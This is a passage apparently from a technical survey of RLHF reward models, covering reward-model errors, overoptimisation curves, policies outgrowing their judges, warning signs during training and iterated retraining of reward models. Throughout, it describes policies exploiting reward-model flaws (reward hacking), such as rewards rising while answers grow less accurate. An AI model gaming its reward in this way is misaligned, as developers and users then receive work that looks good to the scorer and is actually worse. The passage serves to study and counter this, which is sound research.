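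Their remedy merges scores that are too close to distinguish reliably, deliberately creating small plateaus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four public reward models, with and without merging. Merging helped by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons, and they found no significant losses in the other 14. Each comparison had only three runs per method, so the lack of significant losses should be read with care. In one case, average maths accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed. They also warn that merging could slow learning.

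A reward model should therefore give equally good responses the same score. Identical scores are a problem when the responses differ in quality, and we can't tell the two cases apart from reward variance alone.

### The case for clear differences

The developers of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, took what looks like the opposite view to Zhang and colleagues. Their annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was. On held-out pairs, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators' choice at these rates:

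| Annotator's rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

The developers believed that accuracy on pairs with more distinct responses matters most for improving the assistant. They also changed the loss to require a larger score gap when the annotator's preference was stronger.

As with Anthropic's data, the low accuracy on near-ties may not come from errors in the reward model. Even a perfect reward model would match only 54.7% of the choices when the true difference is 0.19 points. Near-ties also have little effect on the win rate in Zhang and colleagues' formula. A reward model that put every 2% band of the range in the right order but reversed the order within each band would get the closest pairs wrong everywhere, including at the top. The win rate at 2.9 nats would still be above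 0.96.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how good two responses are from how far apart they are in quality. An excellent response and a good one can both be near the top of the starting model's range and still be clearly different, and on either view, errors on such pairs harm training. Llama 2's ratings record only the size of the difference, so a reward model could achieve high accuracy on "significantly better" pairs mostly by telling good responses from bad ones.

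Ranks also don't show how large the differences in quality are. If the top tenth of the starting model's responses are about equally useful, few users would notice a drop in win rate from 0.98 to 0.92. But if only one response in 50 contains a correct proof, the order at the very top is crucial. As a policy improves, it produces fewer weak responses, so the clear-cut pairs that Llama 2's developers emphasised may become rarer among its samples. Finer distinctions would then matter more late in training than at the start.

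### Errors that do no harm, or even help

A 2026 study disputes the assumption that every error is a cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, follow what happens during policy-gradient training instead of looking only at its end point. In their simplest case, each response y has its own logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

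π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

If a response scores below the policy's average, training pushes its probability down anyway, so the exact score hardly matters. Errors on responses whose probability π(y) is close to zero also have little effect.

The same factor can keep a policy writing mediocre responses. Shang and colleagues simulate a case where the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy initially writes the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the average reward is −0.8. The mediocre response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.16 and the best one's at 0.018. The mediocre response's logit rises almost nine times as fast because the policy writes that response more often.

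If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, that response's logit starts to fall and the best response's logit rises at about 0.02. The error helps because the mediocre response stops competing with the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best response is rare enough at first, training on the correct reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the incorrect one. The opposite error, giving a bad but common response a middling score, can slow training even if the score is too low for the model to settle on that response.

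Rewarding partial success can cause a similar problem. The team trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one if it earned half a point for each, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both.

They then changed the usual accuracy measure so that it ignores ranking mistakes when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this version usually predicted the benefit of training better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlations with that benefit were still below 0.4, and some were negative, so it leaves much of a reward model's usefulness unexplained.

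These results and the theorem agree that errors at the bottom of the range do little harm. They differ on the middle of the range because Zhang and colleagues describe the exact optimum, where a high score multiplies a response's probability by the same factor whether the response was common or rare at the start. In actual training, a rare excellent response gains probability slowly, and an overrated mediocre one can displace it before it becomes common. Both analyses imply that scoring a mediocre response too high is usually worse than scoring it too low.

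Errors on rare responses don't always stay harmless. The guarantee in Shang and colleagues' proof covers a limited period of training, and the maximum initial probability it allows for these responses shrinks exponentially as that period grows. A reward model's error on an excellent kind of answer may have no effect while the policy almost never writes such answers, but it can start to matter once the policy has learned to write them.

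## What happens when a policy outgrows its reward model

If a reward model makes its worst errors on responses that the policy rarely writes at first, most of the harm should come late in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes one run where this happened. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote two short stories for each prompt. A judge of the same size reasoned about them in text and picked one, and a DPO update then made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge stayed fixed throughout the run. Every ten steps, the policy received two Elo ratings, one based on this judge's verdicts and the other on those of a 32-billion-parameter judge, which served as the gold reward.

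The gold rating and the training judge's rating both rose at first. The gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the training judge's rating rose from 1808 to 1971 over the same period. The two ratings are on separate scales, so their values can't be compared directly, but the changes within each can. A story from step 460 should beat one from step 320 about 72% of the time according to the training judge's ratings, but lose about 85% of the time according to the gold ratings.

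This was a single run, but it ended badly enough that a policy trained with a much less accurate judge caught up. That judge was the same 4-billion-parameter model before any training as a judge, and it agreed with the gold judge on 60% of held-out pairs, compared with 83% after training. The policy trained with the untrained judge was still behind at step 450, with a gold rating of 414 against 577, but its rating was 542 at step 460.

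### Gold score against KL divergence

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with ordinary reward models in 2022 and fitted formulas to it. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues give a reason for using the square root. When training changes a policy by a small amount δ, the KL divergence grows as δ², but the expected reward usually grows as δ. Reward should therefore rise in a straight line against √KL, and in their experiments it roughly did for much of training.

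If the starting policy's average gold score is zero, the formulas are

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A larger α increases the early gain, and a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 19 drafts (2 nats), selecting from about 8,000 drafts (8 nats) would be no better than taking the first one. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

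Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula describes averages, though, and results for single prompts follow it much less closely. One prompt asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten drafts, a tiny reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top draft out of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The top draft out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and even the gold reward model scored it above the sponge, at 0.55.

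Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. A lower β can move the peak a long way, because the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence (d²) of 20 nats, and lowering β to 0.3 moves it to 106 nats.

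The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only if the comparisons were new. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of pure guessing, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

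Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against a reward model than one with 1.2 billion, since it started with a higher gold score. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also similar. This is some evidence against the idea that better policies exploit a reward model faster, but the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

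Sources disagree about whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a stronger penalty does. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL distance, runs with a penalty had higher reward-model scores but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

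### Noise and unfamiliar responses

A widening gap doesn't have to end in a fall. As noted earlier, a very high score is still good evidence of quality if the errors are independent and normally distributed. If quality is normally distributed too, a response that scores s points above average has an expected quality above average by

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the errors have half the variance of quality, a response three points above average in score is two points above average in quality. The gap between score and quality grows as the score rises, but quality keeps rising too.

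This kind of noise alone doesn't explain why the gold scores fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training range, and suggest that β is smaller for larger reward models because they are more accurate on such responses. This explanation fits the argument about missing coverage, but they didn't test it by adding the late policies' responses to the training data.

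Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more careful, and points out that quality doesn't always follow the same curve when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward. Some errors are harmless, such as a constant added to every score, while others can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

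The curve also appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

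### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A dataset has M comparisons, a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. The gain in gold reward is then at most

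σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The best of N independent normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about the reward of any other response, so the best guess for each of those is the average. This flat estimate is an extreme case of the plateau described earlier.

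Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise the maximum gain. Aouad and colleagues collected 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. If nothing learned from one prompt carried over to another, p would be 1/1,000 and the limit on useful divergence would be about 6.4 nats. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats to this limit, which raises the maximum gain by about 8% if p is 1 and about 17% if p is 1/1,000.

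Real reward models generalise to responses they haven't seen, so it's a bit surprising how well the formula works. With a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. All the training responses came from one fixed model, so the result is about the value of more comparisons from that model. Comparisons of better responses might be more useful.

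### Two reward models from one dataset

Outside such experiments, there is no gold reward to compare with, so Bai and colleagues tried a substitute that resembles a test set. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train policies and the other only to score them.

The two reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. When small policies trained against equally small reward models, the largest reward model eventually gave their responses low scores.

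Bai and colleagues say that these experiments aren't conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. The two halves came from the same generators and the same crowdworkers. If neither half contained excellent responses, both reward models might overrate the same mediocre ones, and their scores would keep agreeing. The test mostly detects errors that depend on which comparisons happened to be in which half. So a gap between the two is a real warning, but the policy may have got into trouble well before 150,000 samples. (The responses in this experiment were also very short, at most 32 tokens.)

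### Predicted and actual Elo ratings

Bai and colleagues tested their final assistants directly by having crowdworkers talk to snapshots of the policy from different points in training and choose between their replies. The policy improved a lot over training, but its Elo ratings rose less than the reward model's scores had predicted.

Bai and colleagues list two possible causes of the shortfall besides a reward model that couldn't judge the better replies. One is that score differences may not add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, people's preference for A over C may be weaker than a four-point lead implies.

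The other reason the prediction was too high is that it was based on different conversations from those in the crowdworkers' test. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had written. In the test, the two snapshots being compared wrote all the assistant's replies. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its average scores accounted for a significant part of the gap.

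They then had the reward model pick a winner for each pair of replies in those conversations and calculated Elo ratings from its picks. This made little difference, so the exact size of the scores wasn't the problem. That left disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same replies. Only this disagreement is evidence that the reward model misjudged the replies, and a lack of strong responses in its training data is just one possible reason for it.

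### When better models stop helping

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether better starting policies and better reward models lead to better results, rather than following one policy for a long time. They made ten policies by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, and ten reward models by training on up to 100,000 preference pairs. They then ran PPO on every combination and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

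Results improved as the policy and reward models got better, but only up to a point. The usual checks didn't explain the plateau. The policies answered the reinforcement learning prompts about as well as their own test questions, and the reward models ranked the dataset's answers to those prompts about as well as their usual test pairs.

The reward model did worse on answers that the policies had written. Lu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, collected answers from their best and fifth-best policies, and asked annotators with computer science expertise to choose the better one. Their best reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of the pairs (the abstract gives 35%). Agreement stayed between 60% and 61% with Llama 2 models of 13 or 70 billion parameters.

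That seems to be only partly a failure on unfamiliar responses. On ordinary held-out pairs, the reward models were apparently right just 66% to 68% of the time (the paper's table seems to have two column headings swapped). If so, their accuracy was only six or seven points lower on the policies' answers. Some of that drop may again come from pairs of answers that are close in quality.

Lu and colleagues next removed the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, and repeated the training. The resulting policy was significantly better. To avoid needing annotators, they had GPT-4 write 30 deliberately worse answers to each prompt. They counted a prompt as risky if the reward model scored some of these above the reference answer and the policy was fairly likely to write them. Removing the riskiest 20% of prompts improved results and reduced the levelling-off, while removing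 a random 20% made no significant difference. The benefit was largest when they removed about 40%, and shrank when they removed more.

One weaker variant of the method used good answers to other questions, and another used adversarial text designed to fool the reward model. The adversarial text worked worst. It reliably fooled the reward model, but the policy would almost never have produced it, so those errors had little to do with training.

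Removing prompts helped even though it adds no strong responses to the preference data. Some of the lost improvement therefore came from bad rewards on particular prompts, and a developer can recover that part without new labels. But the runs were short, with 200 PPO steps of 32 prompts each, so the levelling-off isn't the late decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

### Judge size, policy size and training length

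*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, varies more of these factors in one setting. It trains all its judges with the gold judge's verdicts on pairs of human-written Reddit stories. Some are trained by imitation to give only a verdict. Others, like the one in the run at the start of this section, are trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving one.

At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out stories more often than the other kind of judge did, but they were usually worse for training. The table shows the difference between the highest gold ratings that policies reached with the two kinds of judge.

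| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of verdict-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Each row compares only two runs, and the intervals don't include the variation that repeated training would show. The pattern also held during the training of a single reasoning judge. Its agreement with the gold judge on held-out pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

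Making the judge bigger helped, even when it was already bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak gold rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge to 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. But among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

Larger policies also reached higher peaks, but with a reasoning judge they declined sooner. Against the same 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at roughly step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Stronger policies seem to outgrow their judge faster here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved in KL divergence, and a larger policy might move the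 same distance in fewer steps.

Some policies don't train far enough. In a separate set of runs with a verdict-only judge, weakening the DPO penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. With the stronger penalties, the policies could still have improved a lot from the judge's feedback when training stopped.

The gold judge may be unreliable too. It learned from votes on human-written stories, so the policies' later stories may also be outside its range, and like the more successful judges it gives only a verdict. One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. A much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is therefore uncertain, but the general warning about choosing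 a judge by held-out accuracy agrees with the PPO results described earlier.

### Signs to watch during training

The easiest way to check whether a policy has outgrown its reward model is to see whether its scores are still in the range of the scores in the preference data. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness scores left that range when their policies had become too evasive. This check fails if the reward model's scores plateau. For example, if the reward model gives 5 to every answer with five or more correct points, the scores look normal however far the policy has moved beyond the preference data.

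Measuring how unfamiliar the responses are avoids this. To spot harmful requests, Bai and colleagues calculated how far a prompt's internal activations were from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts, and a developer could do the same for responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares a policy's hidden states in a case where the reward model had come to favour apologies, and reports that they help to identify the exploitative responses. The illustration includes only eight exploitative responses and eight normal ones. An excellent response may also look just as unfamiliar as a bad one.

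A second reward model that isn't used to train the policy is a stronger check. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising for one reward model can fail to raise the score from another trained on the same data. When the second score stops rising, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the first reward model. When both scores rise, the two models may still share a mistake. The check should be more informative if the second reward model has a different base model and, ideally, is trained on data from different generators.

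Several reward models together provide another sign, which is how much they disagree. Write the score from reward model i as

rᵢ = true quality + c + eᵢ

where c is an error that all of them make and eᵢ is specific to one. Disagreement depends only on the eᵢ. Averaging reduces those errors too, but c remains in full, so a policy can exploit it while the reward models agree perfectly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, especially if their members differ from pretraining onward, but don't eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on school maths problems with a group of evaluators got steadily higher rewards late in training while its answers became less accurate.

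A shrinking spread of scores among responses to the same prompt suggests a plateau, but it could also mean that the policy has started to write nearly the same response every time, which reinforcement learning tends to cause. Checking how varied the texts are helps distinguish the two. A wide spread doesn't rule out a plateau, because it may come from differences in wording or length.

The most direct check is to have people compare the policy's highest-scoring responses with others. As noted earlier, the reward model overrates many of the top-scoring responses, so they will be somewhat worse than their scores suggest even early in training. Having people also compare a random sample of current responses with others shows how good the policy is overall, and repeating both comparisons at several points in training shows whether things are getting worse. As the Elo results showed, the reward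 model also has to score the same conversations that people judge.

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, and detecting a small difference takes many of them. With about 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of five percentage points. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so many of the labels will be debatable. A labeller who sees one pair of stories at a time may also like an opening line without knowing that nearly all the other stories begin the same way.

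## Retraining the reward model on the improved policy's responses

When people's comparisons show that a policy has outgrown its reward model, a developer can have people label the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on them. Each such retraining is a refresh. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the whole loop as an algorithm. It starts from a fine-tuned policy π₀, and round k goes as follows:

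1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy, πₖ₋₁.
2. Have labellers choose the better response in each pair.
3. Combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined pairs.
5. Pick a starting policy and train it with the new reward model to get πₖ.

Retraining the reward model on each improved policy's responses might succeed where sampling more from π₀ would not. Suppose that each round of training makes the previous policy's best 1% of responses typical. After three rounds, a typical response is one that π₀ would produce once in a million samples. A developer who sampled only from π₀ would need about a trillion pairs to get one in which both responses were that good, while almost any pair from π₃ would qualify. However, every reward model has to rank its policy's best responses well enough for the next round to work.

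### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues proposed the loop in 2022 and called it "iterated online RLHF". They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of data in that range. A policy trained to score highly should write responses in that range, so they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, which produced the 22,000 helpfulness comparisons described earlier.

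Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so a pair from the latest policy may contain two versions of the same answer. To counter this, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to several snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. They consider this only a partial fix.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained this way to earlier ones. But the new assistants also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of ordinary responses and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the ordinary responses, the best-of-16 responses and the RLHF policies' responses. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, using the same settings.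 Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

Replacing two-thirds of the ordinary comparisons with comparisons of better responses improved the policy without any extra labels. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from using the improved policy's responses, since half of the replacements compared best-of-16 responses from the original model. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed, because they came mostly from each dataset's own comparisons. The crowdworkers may also have improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

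Meta's developers followed a similar schedule for Llama 2 in 2023. They collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. They wrote that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it is never trained on the new policy's responses, so they gathered fresh comparisons from the latest versions before each new round of tuning. To keep the pairs diverse, they drew the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the sampling temperature. The reward models improved as the batches came in, but the data was becoming larger and fresher at the same time, so the trend doesn't show whether size or freshness mattered.

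The developers also kept older public comparisons of other models' responses in the reward model's training data. They saw no harm from this and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. The policy's training also suggests that old data can be worth keeping. The third version of the policy, which trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then began to include the best samples from all earlier versions and saw considerable improvement.

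### Four rounds in a small simulation

Wolf and colleagues systematically tested the open choices in the algorithm. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every setup eight times.

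One study compared three options for the preference data: using only the newest pairs, using all pairs so far, and drawing a fixed number of pairs evenly from all rounds. By round four, every option did much better than a single round of training. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Using all the pairs worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

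The option with only the newest pairs is the most informative about freshness. It uses 1,000 comparisons in round four, the same number as in round one, and trains the policy from the same starting point. The main difference is that a better policy wrote the responses. The improvement is therefore good evidence that fresh responses help by themselves, although this setup had only four repeats. Drawing the same number of pairs evenly from all rounds did slightly better again, so old responses still have some value at equal size. Using everything means four times as many comparisons by round four, and that probably explains a good part of its lead. (It costs no extra labels, since the developer has already paid for the old ones.)

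The first round may be an easy baseline to beat, because it had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Comparing the three options doesn't show whether collecting 4,000 comparisons of π₀'s responses all at once would have done as well as four rounds of 1,000.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of, or as well as, the old data. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods was clearly better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to the results from training on all the data.

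The choice of starting policy in step 5 had the largest effect. Going back to π₀ every round, as Bai and colleagues did, was the most reliable option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies continued this way overoptimised in both of the first two rounds, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model was new each time. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

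Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to the policy's loss of variety, which fits the earlier point that rare responses gain probability slowly. If the policy has almost stopped writing good responses, a corrected reward model gets few chances to reward them. The loss of variety also spoils the next round's comparisons. Restarting from π₀ avoids both problems, but each round must then repeat the progress the policy had already made.

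Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup. By then the reward model's average scores were close to the gold scores, which left less to gain. To look beyond averages, Wolf and colleagues put both sets of scores on a common scale and measured how much their distributions differed. In every round, the difference grew again once the policy had moved far enough. But this measure can miss serious errors. If gold scores are spread symmetrically around their average, a reward model that ranks every response in reverse order can produce the same distribution.

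These results come from models far smaller than any chat assistant, trained on simulated labels. The gold reward model is equally consistent in every round, whereas people may find the later, better responses harder to compare, so the results could overstate how useful later rounds would be in practice. Larger reward models also overoptimise less, so a real project might start from a better position and have less to gain from retraining.

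### Adapting the reward model without new human labels

Since labels are slow and expensive, several groups have tried to adapt the reward model to the current policy without asking people again. The most principled attempt is the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, which gives an old pair more weight if the current policy would be likely to write its responses. If π is the current policy and the pair contains a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the weight is

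w = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x))

With unlimited data, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new ones, which removes the covariate shift described earlier.

In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a gold reward model compared its summaries with reference ones. Standard PPO won 62.9% of the comparisons and the full method won 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But Ackermann and colleagues changed something else as well. At each retraining they also began to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from π₀. A separate experiment with one run per method shows how much that contributed:

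| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Same reward model, KL penalty measured from a later policy | 67.5% |
| Full method with one reweighted reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method with two reweighted reward models | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The weights themselves were also almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues flattened them heavily, using

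w = (P / (0.9·P₀ + 0.1·P))^0.001

where P and P₀ are the probabilities of the pair's two responses under the current policy and under π₀. However large P becomes, this never exceeds 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.9. So the reweighted reward models trained on practically the same data as the first one, and it's hard to say how much of the remaining gain comes from correcting the shift.

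Ackermann and colleagues had good reason to flatten the weights, because the unflattened formula can discard almost all the old data. If the policy now writes only what used to be π₀'s best 1% of responses, the formula gives zero weight to every old pair unless both of its responses are in that 1%, which is true of one pair in 10,000. A dataset of 44,000 comparisons would shrink to about four. The error bound they prove reflects this, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

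Reweighting the training pairs cannot help with responses that are missing from the data. In the earlier example about correct points, the rising, flat and falling functions have the same loss on each training pair, so they have the same total loss whatever the weights.

### Using the new responses without knowing which is better

Other methods use the current policy's responses but have no labels for them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *MetaRM* that a fixed reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt grow closer together as the policy trains, so they train the reward model to spread these scores out. At each step, they temporarily shift its parameters in the direction that separates the scores of the new responses. They then calculate the ordinary loss on old labelled pairs with the shifted parameters and use its gradient to update the original parameters. The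 reward model therefore learns most from old pairs that also help it tell the new responses apart.

They repeated the loop for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 compared each round's policy with the policy before any reinforcement learning, and preferred the new one in these percentages of cases:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
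| Harmlessness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Helpfulness | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | – |
| Summarisation | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

Human judges agreed about when each policy peaked. So three or four rounds with the same labels can help a lot, but after that results get worse. One possible reason is that the method doesn't determine which of two new responses should score higher, or whether their scores should differ at all. Viswanathan and colleagues' Wimbledon example showed that equally good answers can get different scores, and widening those differences adds noise.

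In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) get preference labels from agreement among the policy's own responses. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, they treat a response from it as better than one from outside it. Retraining a reward model on these pairs and then retraining the policy raised the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. The test had 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of almost two points, and the human result could easily be chance. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method for their summarisation test, it did worse than standard PPO on average.

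Agreement among a policy's responses is a sensible guide to quality when correct answers tend to coincide and mistakes vary, but it is a bad way to identify excellent answers. If a policy writes a nine-point answer once in ten attempts and nearly the same five-point answer the other nine times, the nine-point answer can only appear as the rejected response in a preference pair.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapt a reward model to new responses without labelling them. They add a second output that measures how different the model's hidden states are for labelled and unlabelled text, and they train the rest of the network to shrink that difference while it learns from the labels. They hope this leaves a notion of quality common to both. In the test closest to the present problem, a reward model learned from short fragments of arguments and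 then scored long student essays. The method raised the rank correlation with the essays' true grades from 0.508 to 0.556. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855, so the method closed about a seventh of the gap.

Switching to a new language or a longer format is a different kind of change from improving the policy. The reward model's score is a linear function of the hidden state, so if the hidden states of old and new responses had the same distribution, both sets would get the same average score. That would be wrong if the new responses came from a much better policy. The reward model might still rank the new responses correctly among themselves, but its average score would no longer reflect the improvement.

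### When the old reward model labels its own replacement

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy with the current reward model, then have the policies from before and after this step answer the same prompts. They treat the newer policy's response as the better one and retrain the reward model on these pairs, mixed with other pairs that the old reward model had labelled.

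Retraining the reward model gave the best headline result of the methods discussed here. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way won 54.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more of the prompts to train the policy. A different policy, Mistral 7B, scored 46.8% when trained with the retrained reward model and 42.0% with the old one, so the reward model's improvement doesn't seem to be specific to one policy.

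The newer response is better only while training is going well. In the story-writing run described earlier, labelling the policy's late stories as better than those from its peak would have been wrong for about 85% of the pairs, judged by the gold ratings. This was also when the reward model most needed correcting. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited rounds could lead to overoptimisation. They choose among the policy's snapshots before building the pairs, but they use the old reward model's scores, which were still rising in that story run.

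They also filter the pairs with the old reward model. If it scores the newer response below the older one by more than one standard deviation of its scores for the older responses, they discard the pair as noise. This can remove useful pairs. The falling function, for example, gives a five-point answer a score of 5 and a nine-point answer a score of 1. If the old policy wrote the five-point answer and the new policy wrote the nine-point one, the filter would discard the pair, even though the assumed label is correct and could have helped correct the reward model's error.

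The general problem is easiest to see if the old reward model supplies all the labels. Say it gives response A a probability p of beating response B, and a developer draws the label with that probability. If the new reward model gives A a probability q, its expected loss on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

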